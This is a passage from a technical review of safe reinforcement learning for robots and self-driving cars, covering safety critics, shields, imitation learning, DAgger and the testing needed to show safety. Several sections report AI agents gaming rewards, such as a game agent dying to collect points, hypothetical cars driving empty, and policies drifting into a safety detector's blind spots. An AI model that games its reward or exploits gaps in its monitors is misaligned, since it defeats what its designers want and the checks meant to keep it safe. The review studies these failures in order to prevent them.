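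In simulation, an agent learning to cross a narrow bridge between lava pits fell into the lava 1 per cent of the time. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning to run at 0.4, and a version without the critic fell about three times as often. A robot hand turning a cube dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method, but the unconstrained version was better at the task. There is also a proof that every policy tried during training is safe, but it assumes that the critic is exactly right and that its earlier training covered every state and action that comes up later. The experiments did not meet those conditions.

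*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses the critic to switch between two policies. A task policy proposes actions to maximise reward. If the critic scores a proposed action as too risky, a recovery policy, trained only to reduce risk, acts instead. The task policy then learns from the result as if its own proposal had caused it. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed the task because it could not connect its unsafe proposals with what followed.

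The Recovery RL experiments are the best evidence on where in a control system a hazard detector should be used, because four rival methods received the same pre-trained critic and used it to modify the training of a single policy. Recovery RL achieved between 2 and 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method on six simulated tasks, and 3 times as many on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. The rivals often completed a similar number of tasks but with many more violations.

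The advantage depended on a good recovery policy. In one task, a robot arm had to pull out a block without toppling its neighbours. Recovery RL did well when it planned its recoveries with a learned model of the dynamics, and much worse when it didn't. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, which means the detector had flagged the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation.

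Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, blend the two policies. An "instinct" network sees the proposed action and outputs both an alternative and a number m between 0 and 1:

executed action = m × proposed action + (1 − m) × instinct action

The instinct first learns by reinforcement learning on one task where mistakes are harmless. Its reward shrinks as m falls, which discourages needless interference, and turns sharply negative when the agent enters a hazard. The instinct is then frozen, and a new policy learns a different task from scratch. In simulation, the pair had far fewer violations than ordinary reinforcement learning and performed about as well. It also did significantly better than a single policy pre-trained among hazards, which supports keeping knowledge of danger in a separate network. But the method assumes that hazards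 look the same in every task. And because the same network detects hazards and produces the response, engineers can't replace the response without retraining the detector.

### Joining an object detector to a proven rule

The detector has a simpler job if it only has to report where things are. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) trained an object detector on artificial images made by pasting one picture of each object onto a background. A separate monitor uses the detected positions to check whether a proposed action is safe. The team derived the monitor from equations of motion and verified it with a theorem prover. If an action fails the check, the system picks a safe one at random. The policy still receives the full image, so this is another checked end-to-end design.

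For a vehicle approaching a fixed obstacle, the monitor allows an acceleration a for the next T seconds if

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2vT)

where d is the measured distance, v the speed, B the maximum braking and ε a margin for detection error. Take the earlier car, travelling at 15 metres per second with braking of 7.5 metres per second squared, and suppose it makes a decision every half second. To hold its speed, it needs d − ε to exceed 22.5 metres, which is 7.5 metres of travel plus 15 to stop. If the detector can be wrong by a metre, the measured distance has to exceed 23.5.

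Hunt and colleagues compared this system with ordinary reinforcement learning in four simple simulated settings. The figures are medians over at least four runs, and the unsafe actions are totals for the whole of training:

| Setting | Reward, ordinary | Reward, checked | Unsafe actions, ordinary | Unsafe actions, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect some symbols, avoid others | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
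| Follow another car | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Clear up items among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

In the last setting, hitting an obstacle produces more items to clear up, and so more reward. The monitor blocks that strategy. But neither system learned the last two tasks well, so those results give little evidence of how much reward a capable policy would lose by acting safely.

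The zeros come with a proof that assumes detected positions are never wrong by more than ε, the equations of motion are right, and a safe action always exists. These assumptions are reasonable for a few shapes on a plain background. The first is much harder to meet on a road, where the detector may miss a pedestrian altogether. A margin for error can't help in that case, because there is no measured position to apply it to.

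### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has kept these basic structures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) trains a critic to judge options, which are actions lasting several steps. On one map, the agent must avoid a military zone, and also a school during school hours. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of each action from a known model of a grid world with slippery lava, and hides the risky ones from the agent. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated walking robots and hands control to an existing recovery controller whenever the robot leaves a safe region that the designers have defined.

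| Experiment | Source of the alarm | Violations | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, critic trained beforehand | Learned critic | Near zero | Solved the task |
| The same, critic trained along the way | Learned critic | 87 and 83 per cent fewer than the two rivals that reliably solved the task | Solved the task |
| *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, lava | Calculated risk | A small number; the unshielded agent had them throughout training | High early in training; the unshielded agent reached a reasonable level |
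| Daneshmand and colleagues, three robots | Designers' safe region | 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than a standard algorithm | Equal or higher |

Counting violations alone can mislead. In the option-shielding experiment, several other methods also had few violations, but they never learned to solve the task. Only that experiment used a learned detector, so the large reductions in falls for the walking robots show the value of intervening when the boundary and the recovery controller are already available. Even then, 8.7 per cent of recoveries on a four-legged robot called Ant ended in a fall. Daneshmand and colleagues' agent still reached the required reward in all ten training runs, while none of five rival methods reached it in any run.

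*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares a learned critic with SafeFall, a supervised fall predictor. When something disturbed the robot on flat ground, the critic raised false alarms in 7.4 per cent of safe episodes and SafeFall in 1.6 per cent. On uneven ground, the figures were 6.1 and 1.3 per cent. However, when each was used as the detector during reinforcement learning, the critic gave better results under disturbances, especially on uneven ground.

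### Does the policy learn to be safe?

An agent may keep proposing unsafe actions if it never experiences their consequences. The Pong agent did, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier control studies in which policies that did not account for a safety filter repeatedly attempted unsafe actions. The safety record of such a system is weak evidence of how the policy would behave without the detector.

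One reply is that the filter should stay in place after training. The same paper proves that training inside a suitable filter need not lower the best performance a safe policy can reach. Daneshmand and colleagues likewise assume that the recovery controller stays in place after training. They also bound how much the policy's reward would change without the controller. The bound shrinks as the safe region grows, so they widen the region gradually during training.

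Another response is to give the policy a reason to avoid interventions. Saunders and colleagues penalised each blocked proposal. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and in use, so being overridden puts the policy at a disadvantage during training, and it learns tactics that rarely trigger the filter. Geiger and Straehle recommended the same arrangement for imitation learners. It should matter more for a reinforcement learner, which can change its tactics in response to the filter.

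The policy also has to learn correctly from steps when something else was in control. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on the action the machine carried out. Recovery RL does this for its safety critic, but trains the task policy on the action that policy proposed, treating the recovery as part of the environment's response. Daneshmand and colleagues accept that this relabelling works for Recovery RL's Q-learning method, but show that it biases methods that learn only from the current policy's behaviour. Their correction excludes recovery steps when adjusting action probabilities but still counts the reward earned during them.

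Another difficulty is that Recovery RL's critic predicts failures of the task and backup policies together, so the states it classes as safe change whenever the task policy does. *RECREG* (2026) instead classes a state as safe if the backup policy alone could keep the risk low from there. This label doesn't depend on the task policy, which allows the paper to prove that the task policy converges.

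### Does the policy find the detector's blind spots?

A detector that stays in place can still miss hazards, and a policy in training may move towards the ones it misses. The Road Runner agent did so because dying earned points. Its random exploration in effect searched for images that the Blocker misjudged, and the agent learned to repeat whatever was rewarded. In Pong, by contrast, the Blocker stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone, even by an agent previously rewarded for entering it. The zone was simple enough for 120 examples to cover.

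A policy can also drift into a blind spot even when it gains nothing from the hazard. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes a cart-and-pole system with a pre-trained safety policy. The task policy had different goals, so it took the cart to states that the safety policy had seldom visited in training. In one failure, the system switched to the safety policy in time, but the safety policy could not recover. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the harm from classifier errors allows for the same effect. When the classifier keeps learning, the bound gains an extra term that grows with the change in how often the policy visits each state.

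*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, with a rich enough range of possible policies, some exploitation of an imperfect learned model is inevitable. It adds that small, rare errors are unlikely to matter much for safety in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews language models trained on rewards from an automatic checker, suggests which errors do matter. When a checker wrongly rewarded the word "python", the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. An error that occurred only half the time was not exploited, because it earned too little reward. This kind of checker sets the reward directly, whereas a blocker's miss benefits the policy only if the hazard leads to more reward. Designers can therefore reduce the danger by removing rewards for harmful outcomes, although they may not know about all such rewards, as with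 the extra points in Road Runner.

The other remedies concern the detector. Saunders and colleagues propose new rounds of human labelling as the agent's behaviour changes. Recovery RL updates its critic and recovery policy during training, but switching off those updates hurt performance much less than skipping the initial training on recorded violations. *SEVI* (2026), which trains robots in the real world, also starts a recovery when its critic is uncertain. That should help in unfamiliar states, though the slippery-zone experiment in the previous section showed that predictors in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong.

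Engineers can also measure a detector's misses on the actions the trained policy takes, instead of on a fixed test set. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) did this for a critic that screens proposed actions, and found that the critic passed a non-negligible share of the unsafe ones. In that test, whether an action counts as unsafe depends partly on what the policy does afterwards, so the same critic could have a different miss rate with another policy.

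## Which parts should learn from labels and which from rewards?

A detector's miss rate can change with the policy because the policy affects which situations arise. Reinforcement learning optimises an objective that includes this effect, while the objective in supervised training leaves it out.

### The two objectives

Supervised learning looks for the function h, among some set of candidates, that has the lowest expected loss:

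minimise over h: average of ℓ(x, y, h(x)), with (x, y) drawn from D

Here x is an input such as a camera image, y is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty for getting it wrong. The distribution of examples, D, stays the same whatever h outputs. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward:

maximise over π: average of R(s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T), with the sequence drawn from P_π

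R scores a whole sequence of states s and actions a, and P_π is the distribution of sequences that occur when π is in control. Changing π therefore changes both the actions and the situations that count towards the average. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, point out that the first objective is a special case of the second, in which the reward is minus the average loss and actions don't affect the next state.

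A labelled image of a person at the kerb remains useful for every detector that engineers train later. A recorded drive shows only the consequences of what that driver did, so training a policy that brakes later than the driver did requires new drives or a simulator. Rewards are also less informative than labels, because a label gives the right answer for each example, while a penalty for a collision doesn't show which of the 200 decisions in the previous 20 seconds caused it, or what the car should have done instead. Engineers can train a detector on recorded images without its mistakes hurting anyone, but a reinforcement learner's mistakes are harmless only in a simulator.

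Detectors and policies also have to be tested differently. If a detector gets 50 of 1,000 held-out images wrong, its error rate on D is about 5 per cent, give or take 1.4 points, and engineers can use the same images to test a rival detector. They can't compare policies this way on recorded drives. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driver-assistance system openpilot, compared several ways of training a policy. Longer imitation of human recordings gave the lowest path error on recorded data among similar variants, but it added the most at-fault failures in closed-loop simulation.

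### The empty cars

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a company that releases a reasonably safe self-driving car, then lets millions of them continue to learn by reinforcement on real roads. The reward combines safety, usefulness and comfort:

R = c_s R_s + c_u R_u + c_c R_c

R_s is −1 if there is an accident and 0 otherwise. R_u is minus the average shortfall below the speed limit, and R_c is minus the average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. None of these terms depends on carrying passengers, so an empty car driving steadily at the speed limit without an accident would get the maximum score of 0 on all three.

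None of the three terms can be above zero, and the empty cars score almost zero on all of them, so they earn nearly the highest reward possible. A car that carries passengers has to slow down, stop and pull away again, which lowers its score on both speed and jerk. The designers left out the requirement that people be able to use the service. They could add a term for passengers, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a strong enough optimiser would find another gap in the reward. This is *reward misspecification*, a difference between the reward that designers write and the outcome they want. The Road Runner agent that died to collect extra points is a real example from a game.

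Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a learner *strategic* if it changes the world during optimisation in order to increase its reward. To make this precise, they assume a verifier that takes a sequence of states and returns 1 if people would find it acceptable and 0 otherwise. A distribution is δ-aligned if a randomly drawn sequence is acceptable with probability at least 1 − δ. A learner is δ-non-strategic if it learns in a simulator and its policy produces a δ-aligned distribution there. If designers had the verifier as a program, they could subtract a huge penalty from the reward for every unacceptable sequence, but nobody knows how to write that program.

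They then prove that learning from data is non-strategic. The proof treats the dataset as a simulator whose states are the examples (x, y). The function h produces an output for each example but doesn't affect which example comes next. Since the verifier sees only the states and not the outputs, it can't distinguish one h from another. So if the data were acceptable before training, they stay acceptable whichever h training produces.

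For reinforcement learning in a simulator, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a test instead. A person watches randomly drawn runs of the finished policy. If ln(1/ν)/δ runs are all acceptable, the person can conclude with confidence 1 − ν that the policy is δ-aligned in that simulator. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 is unacceptable takes about 3,000 runs. The test assumes that people can recognise every unacceptable run, but they might not notice, for example, that a chatbot is making its users happier by gradually making them less intelligent. On real roads, the test runs would themselves be dangerous, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning in the real world is categorically unsafe.

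### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is narrower than its conclusion suggests. "Non-strategic" means only that the learner can't improve its training score by changing the world. The proof doesn't depend on how accurate h is. Even a detector that labelled every pedestrian as empty road would count as non-strategic, because the verifier never receives its outputs.

The proof also requires that h have no effect on the data. This holds during training, but not once a network trained to copy a driver's steering controls a car, because each output then affects the next image. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a non-strategic learner can do harm after release. They class such harm as malicious use or a "butterfly effect", an unintended consequence of a kind that any technology can have, such as binge viewing after Netflix improved its recommendations. This seems too generous for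 a controller, because a car that leaves the road after copying its driver imperfectly shows an ordinary failure of the controller, not a remote side effect.

Retraining weakens the argument further. Suppose engineers collect images from cars running the current model and use them to train the next one. Each round is supervised learning, but each model affects the data used to train the next, so the proof doesn't cover the series of rounds. If the company also keeps whichever version gets the fewest complaints, it is selecting for a reward, even though no training algorithm computes one.

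Part of the argument survives and supports the separated design. A detector that learns from labels gains nothing in training by making pedestrians rarer or easier to see, whereas a policy that loses reward for each alarm could gain by moving to positions where the detector tends to miss them. But separating the two stages doesn't remove reward misspecification. Even without learning, a second stage that optimises a hand-written objective can exploit whatever the objective leaves out. A planner that maximised the reward above would also leave the passengers behind if its model of the world included that option.

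### Scarce and disputed labels

Labels also have problems. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes manual labelling as accurate but expensive and hard to scale. Automatic labelling is cheaper but adds noise, and rare, dangerous events are underrepresented in the data either way. For *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study at the self-driving company Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to predict whether a stretch of recorded driving would lead to a collision or near miss if Waymo's planner drove it again. They had 80,000 negative examples from human labellers and only 5,600 positive ones. The labels were also specific to that planner.

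People are more likely to disagree about a hazard label than about whether an image contains a bus. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA driving model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. The team built a training dataset of 700,000 video segments with an explanation for each driving decision. When the car gives way to a pedestrian, the labelling rules place the key moment half a second before the car starts to slow down or swerve, so if the driver had reacted later, the same pedestrian would have had a later label.

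The NVIDIA team required annotators to identify the causes of each decision from the two seconds before the key moment, so that they wouldn't explain it by something that happened afterwards. A second annotator checked each human label, and auditors rechecked 10 to 20 per cent. But people verified only about a tenth of the data, and language models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. An automatic evaluator agreed with human evaluators about the quality of these labels 92 per cent of the time. The team doubts that 100 per cent agreement would be a well-defined target, because the cause of a decision in a complex scene is often ambiguous.

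### Small errors that compound

Imitation avoids the need for hazard labels, because every recorded action serves as a label. But a policy trained only on an expert's drives gets little training on the situations its own mistakes lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain how serious this problem can be in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

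Let ε be the average chance of a wrong action in the states the expert visits, T the number of steps, and 1 the largest cost of a step. At each step, the policy may make its first mistake and enter an unfamiliar state, from which it could go on making mistakes for the rest of the drive. That adds a cost of at most ε × T for each of T steps, so

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost and π* is the expert. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the car makes ten decisions per second. Over ten seconds, isolated mistakes would cost 0.1 on average, but the bound allows a cost of 10. Over 20 seconds the figures are 0.2 and 40. Some problems really do show this quadratic growth, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

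If ε instead measures mistakes in the states that the policy itself visits, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road, an expert can correct a small drift in a few steps, so u is small. Beside a cliff, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again.

To make ε small in those states, Ross and colleagues proposed *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation:

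1. Record the expert and train a policy to copy the recorded actions.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

The expert can share control in early rounds so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with irrelevant states. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies the linear bound, up to a constant.

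One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game with a track floating in space. A policy trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help because they were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 examples each, the policy never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy trained only on the expert's play had no examples of being right up against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's policy learned to free itself because its training included those situations.

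DAgger learns from labels, as in supervised learning, but the states it trains on depend on the policy, as in reinforcement learning. It therefore shares some of reinforcement learning's risk, since a partly trained policy has to drive. It also needs an expert who can give the right answer in odd situations, and *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) notes that such corrections are difficult to obtain for driving at scale.

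### Does the error have to grow so fast?

More recent theory shows that plain imitation can do better than the quadratic bound. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses training with the *logarithmic loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 6.9 when it is 0.001.

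Suppose the policy departs from the expert at some point on a fraction p of drives. It loses at most R, the largest possible total reward, on each of those drives and nothing on the rest, so the average reward lost is at most pR. Foster and colleagues prove that training with the logarithmic loss limits p to about log|Π|/n, where n is the number of recorded drives and |Π| the number of candidate policies. This limit doesn't rise with the length of the drive. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals the number of steps, so the bound on lost reward grows in proportion to the length of the drive, not its square. They also prove that DAgger and similar methods can't improve on this without further assumptions.

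The result requires that the expert's policy be among the candidates, that the same parameters be used at every step, and that the expert always do the same thing in the same state. If the expert's choices vary, quadratic growth can return. Human drivers' choices vary, so the result doesn't apply directly to recordings of them. Still, Foster and colleagues found that the imitator's normalised loss didn't grow with the length of the task in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, where the experts were trained programs.

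Imitation is harder when actions are continuous, because a copied steering angle, for example, never matches the expert's exactly and can be slightly wrong at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error of simple policies can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the expert and the system are both smooth and stable. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a worst case in which the error grows by a factor of 2^H over H steps, or about a thousandfold in ten steps.

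That paper also studies a common remedy, action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before predicting again. Policies that decided at every step, but from older observations, did about as well, which suggests that chunking doesn't help simply by reducing the number of decisions. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) instead rounds actions to a fixed set of values, which brings the problem closer to the discrete case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends both chunking and demonstrations with some exploration.

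### Imitation followed by rewards

Driving companies met this problem in practice well before the theory appeared. At Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that 30 million examples were not enough for plain imitation, even with a separate perception system to process the sensor data. They altered the recorded driving to create collisions and departures from the road and penalised the network for them during training, so it learned from these bad outcomes without having to cause them.

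Lu and colleagues went further and combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their policy received the positions of vehicles and other objects from Waymo's perception system, so the study concerns the second stage of a separated design. It maximises

expected reward + λ × average of log π(a | s) over the human recordings

The first term matters most in unusual states, and the second keeps the policy close to human driving where there is plenty of data. The reward is zero unless the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. Within that distance, it falls as the car gets closer.

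The table gives results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the data, which the team selected with the classifier described above. A failure is a ten-second run in which the vehicle has a collision or leaves the road, and progress is the distance it covers relative to the human driver.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
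| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Imitation in a simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

Combining the methods led to 38 per cent fewer failures than the better imitator in the hardest scenes, but that imitator did slightly better across all scenes and made more progress. Plain imitation failed more often than the better imitator in both sets of scenes, even though it used the logarithmic loss and chose among 217 discrete actions, which should help in theory.

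The policy trained on rewards alone resembles the empty cars, but is less extreme. Lu and colleagues didn't reward progress, and the policy covered only 71 per cent of the human driver's distance. Imitation supplied much of what was missing from the reward. The simulator may exaggerate the combined policy's failures, because other vehicles followed their recorded paths and couldn't react. In 15 of 40 sampled failures, a replayed vehicle hit the car after the car had departed from the recorded drive, compared with 6 of 40 for the better imitation policy.

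NVIDIA followed the same order with Alpamayo-R1, an end-to-end design with readable reasoning. The team first trained it on recorded driving and then on the labelled explanations. In the reinforcement stage, the model produces several answers for each clip, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. One reward comes from a large language model that grades the reasoning from 0 to 5. Another checks whether the planned path matches the reasoning, and a third penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human path. The team measured their effects on a version with half a billion parameters:

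| Training | Average path error | Reasoning grade | Reasoning matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus consistency reward | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus safety reward | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The second row shows reward misspecification in a current driving model. When rewarded only for good reasoning, the model gave better explanations but planned slightly worse paths, and those paths matched the explanations less often. The later rewards corrected this, and the safety reward reduced close encounters the most. The improvement in the reasoning grade is weaker evidence, because the same kind of critic set the reward and measured the result.

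Both this training and these results are open-loop, so they lack the closed-loop feedback that most distinguishes the second objective from the first. *Alpamayo-R1* reports closed-loop gains over 75 difficult scenarios, with the off-road rate falling from 17 to 11 per cent and close encounters from 4 to 3 per cent. But those gains came from supervised training on the explanations, and the difference in close encounters is well within the margin of error.

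A later model, Alpamayo 2 Super, was also trained with reinforcement learning. NVIDIA reports a closed-loop score of 1.50 ± 0.13, against 1.37 ± 0.10 for Alpamayo 1.5 Nano, and nearly identical open-loop path errors for the two models, at 0.911 and 0.916 metres. Alpamayo 2 Super is also larger and uses more cameras, so the comparison doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

Most training for driving models is still open-loop, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. The company's AlpaGym software is meant to change that by letting a model learn from its own driving in simulation, where other vehicles can react to it. In NVIDIA's example reward, progress has a weight of 1, a collision −10, leaving the road −5, and distance from the recorded path −0.01. This reward has no term for traffic lights or passengers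 either, so the model has to retain what it learned about them from imitation, unless developers add terms for the failures they notice.

Other work combines labels and rewards in different ways. *AXE* (2026) uses the same safety checks twice. During imitation, the network learns from simulator labels to predict which of 8,192 candidate paths would cause a collision or leave the road. During reinforcement learning, a collision or road departure ends the run with a penalty. *PerlAD* (2026) adds reinforcement learning for speed control because its imitator often collided or never left the starting point. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions after reinforcement learning inside a learned world model, although a policy trained that way may learn to exploit the model's errors.

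*OPTED* (2026) divides the work between two policies. A teacher learns from rewards in a simulator that takes little compute and has maps but no camera images. A student then drives from camera images in a realistic simulator, and the teacher labels the states the student reaches, as the expert does in DAgger. This avoids trial and error with images, which take more compute. *OPTED* states that nobody has yet demonstrated reinforcement learning for end-to-end models at the scale that superhuman driving would require.

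Variants of DAgger show that policies can learn a lot from labels if the labels cover the right states. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a version of DAgger with self-play, in which learned policies drive among each other, scored 14.6 points more than plain imitation on a closed-loop benchmark. The paper attributes one of plain imitation's failures to having too few recordings of the moments before a necessary stop. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) checks the expert's corrections in short simulations before training on them. It improved an existing driving model on several benchmarks, but it depends on the CARLA simulator and assumes that other road users won't react in the short term.

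Human drivers can supply corrections too, by taking over when a deployed system is about to make a mistake. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) tested this in five kinds of difficult scenario. The original model succeeded in 70.9 per cent of closed-loop runs. Training it to copy the takeovers directly raised this to 75.3 per cent, and a method designed to allow for imperfect takeovers raised it to 81.6 per cent. In one case, a pedestrian stepped into the car's path. The original model braked at 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian, while the retrained one braked earlier and harder, at 3.8 metres per second squared, and stopped in time.

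### Where the division holds and where it fails

Labels suit the part of detection that concerns what is there. Whether a person is standing at the kerb, and how far away, has an answer before the controller acts, so people can check it and use a held-out set to measure how often the detector is wrong. Actions have no correct answer to check in advance, because what matters is their outcome. The best-supported approach is to start with imitation, which teaches conventions that nobody can fully write into a reward, and then use rewards in simulation for situations that are rare in human recordings.

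The division is less clear when a detector has to predict whether the controller can still avoid harm. The moment of a collision is easy to label, but labeling when the danger began requires assumptions about what the car could have done. The safety critics and latent filters in earlier sections therefore learned partly from their own estimates of later states. Policies can also learn actions from labels. When an expert can correct a policy's own mistakes, the policy can learn much of what it would have learned from rewards, without the risk that it will exploit a badly written reward.

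Even when a detector only has to find plain objects, its accuracy depends on the policy, because the policy affects which images it receives. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in full view and 20 per cent of those partly hidden behind parked cars. If 5 per cent of pedestrians in the recordings of human driving are partly hidden, the overall miss rate is just under 2 per cent. A policy refined by rewards might drive closer to the parked cars, so that 20 per cent are partly hidden. The same detector would then miss 4.8 per cent. Engineers can respond as DAgger does, by labelling images from the new policy's drives and retraining the detector on them. This is easier for a detector than for a policy, since the labeller only has to mark the pedestrian, not work out what an expert driver would have done.

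## Does a separate detector cut the testing needed to show safety?

Engineers who retrain a detector or a policy have to show that the new version is safe, and the worst failures are so rare that a test may not include any. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of m trials without a failure is (1 − p)^m, or about e^(−pm), which drops to 5 per cent when pm is about 3. This is why the simulator test in the previous section needed 3,000 acceptable runs to rule out a rate of one in 1,000. In general, if engineers see no failures in m trials, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that

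p < 3/m

Showing that a system fails less than once in 100 million trials takes about 300 million trials without a failure. A plan that tolerates one failure takes about 474 million, and engineers have to choose the plan in advance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that extending a test after a failure would raise the chance of passing an unsafe system.

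Human drivers have a record of about one death per 100 million miles. Based on that rate, *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) puts the test distance needed to show safety, measured by road deaths, at 275 million miles. The paper adds that any change to the code invalidates the result.

Testing a camera-based detector directly also requires labels. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, start from the figure that people in Germany drive at least 250 million kilometres per death. One image every 10 metres gives 25 billion images, and the factor of 3 raises this to 75 billion. If the car has to be ten times safer than a human driver, and perception may cause only half of the remaining deaths, the total is 1.5 trillion images. In their most favourable case, labelling these images at five minutes each on the minimum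 wage would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's annual output.

### When failures multiply

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that engineers need on the order of 1/ε examples to validate an end-to-end system, where ε is the acceptable failure rate. With far fewer examples, a system that fails twice as often as it should will probably show no failures, just like an acceptable one. They argue that building a system from meaningful parts can avoid the need for so many examples.

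Now suppose that an accident requires several things, z₁ to z_T, to go wrong at once. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call z₁ *c-approximately independent* of z₂ if

P(z₁ | z₂) ≤ c × P(z₁)

With c equal to 1, the second failure makes the first no more likely. If each failure is c-approximately independent of the ones before it, the chance of an accident is at most

c^T × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

In their example, three components each fail once in a million cases and c is 1.1, so all three fail together about 1.3 times in 10¹⁸. Showing that each component is that reliable takes about 4 million examples without a failure, if the 5 per cent chance of error is divided among the three. The same examples can be used to test all three.

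One of the events can be the hazard itself. A car hits an undetected vehicle only if that vehicle is in a dangerous position. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle there than elsewhere, because dangerous vehicles are close and easy to see. This is plausible for a car directly ahead but less so for pedestrians, who are often dangerous because something hid them. The detector in the previous section's example missed 1 per cent of pedestrians in full view and 20 per cent of those partly hidden. If half the people who step in front of the car were partly hidden, the detector would miss 10.5 per cent of them, more than five times its average miss rate.

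Mobileye's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) applies the argument to three sensing subsystems, each built on a different technology, that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. The car misses a danger or brakes unnecessarily only if at least two subsystems make the same error. Suppose each subsystem makes each kind of error with probability at most p, and any two make the same error together with probability at most cp². With three pairs and two kinds of error, the chance of a wrong vote is then at most 6cp². For a target of one dangerous error in a billion hours, the paper's estimate is that about 100,000 examples would be enough, instead of a billion.

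Multiplying failure rates reduces the testing needed only when each component can prevent a collision if the other fails. A single detector feeding a single planner does not meet this condition, because a failure of either can cause a collision, so their failure rates add. The saving therefore depends on redundancy, which an end-to-end design can get from an added check. For example, if an end-to-end policy drives the car and an independent emergency braking system detects obstacles, both must fail before the car hits one.

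The bound for the whole system also has a residual term. If all the components work properly at least half the time, and g₁ to g_k are the failures of the individual safety functions, then

P(accident) ≤ 2 × [P(g₁) + … + P(g_k)] + P(accident | every function works)

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of the last term and assume the term is close to zero. But it also covers hazards that nobody built a component to detect, and small errors that are each within tolerance but together cause an accident. Component tests can't measure this term, and showing by testing alone that it is below one in 100 million would take 300 million trials of the whole system, the same number as before.

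### Do the components fail independently?

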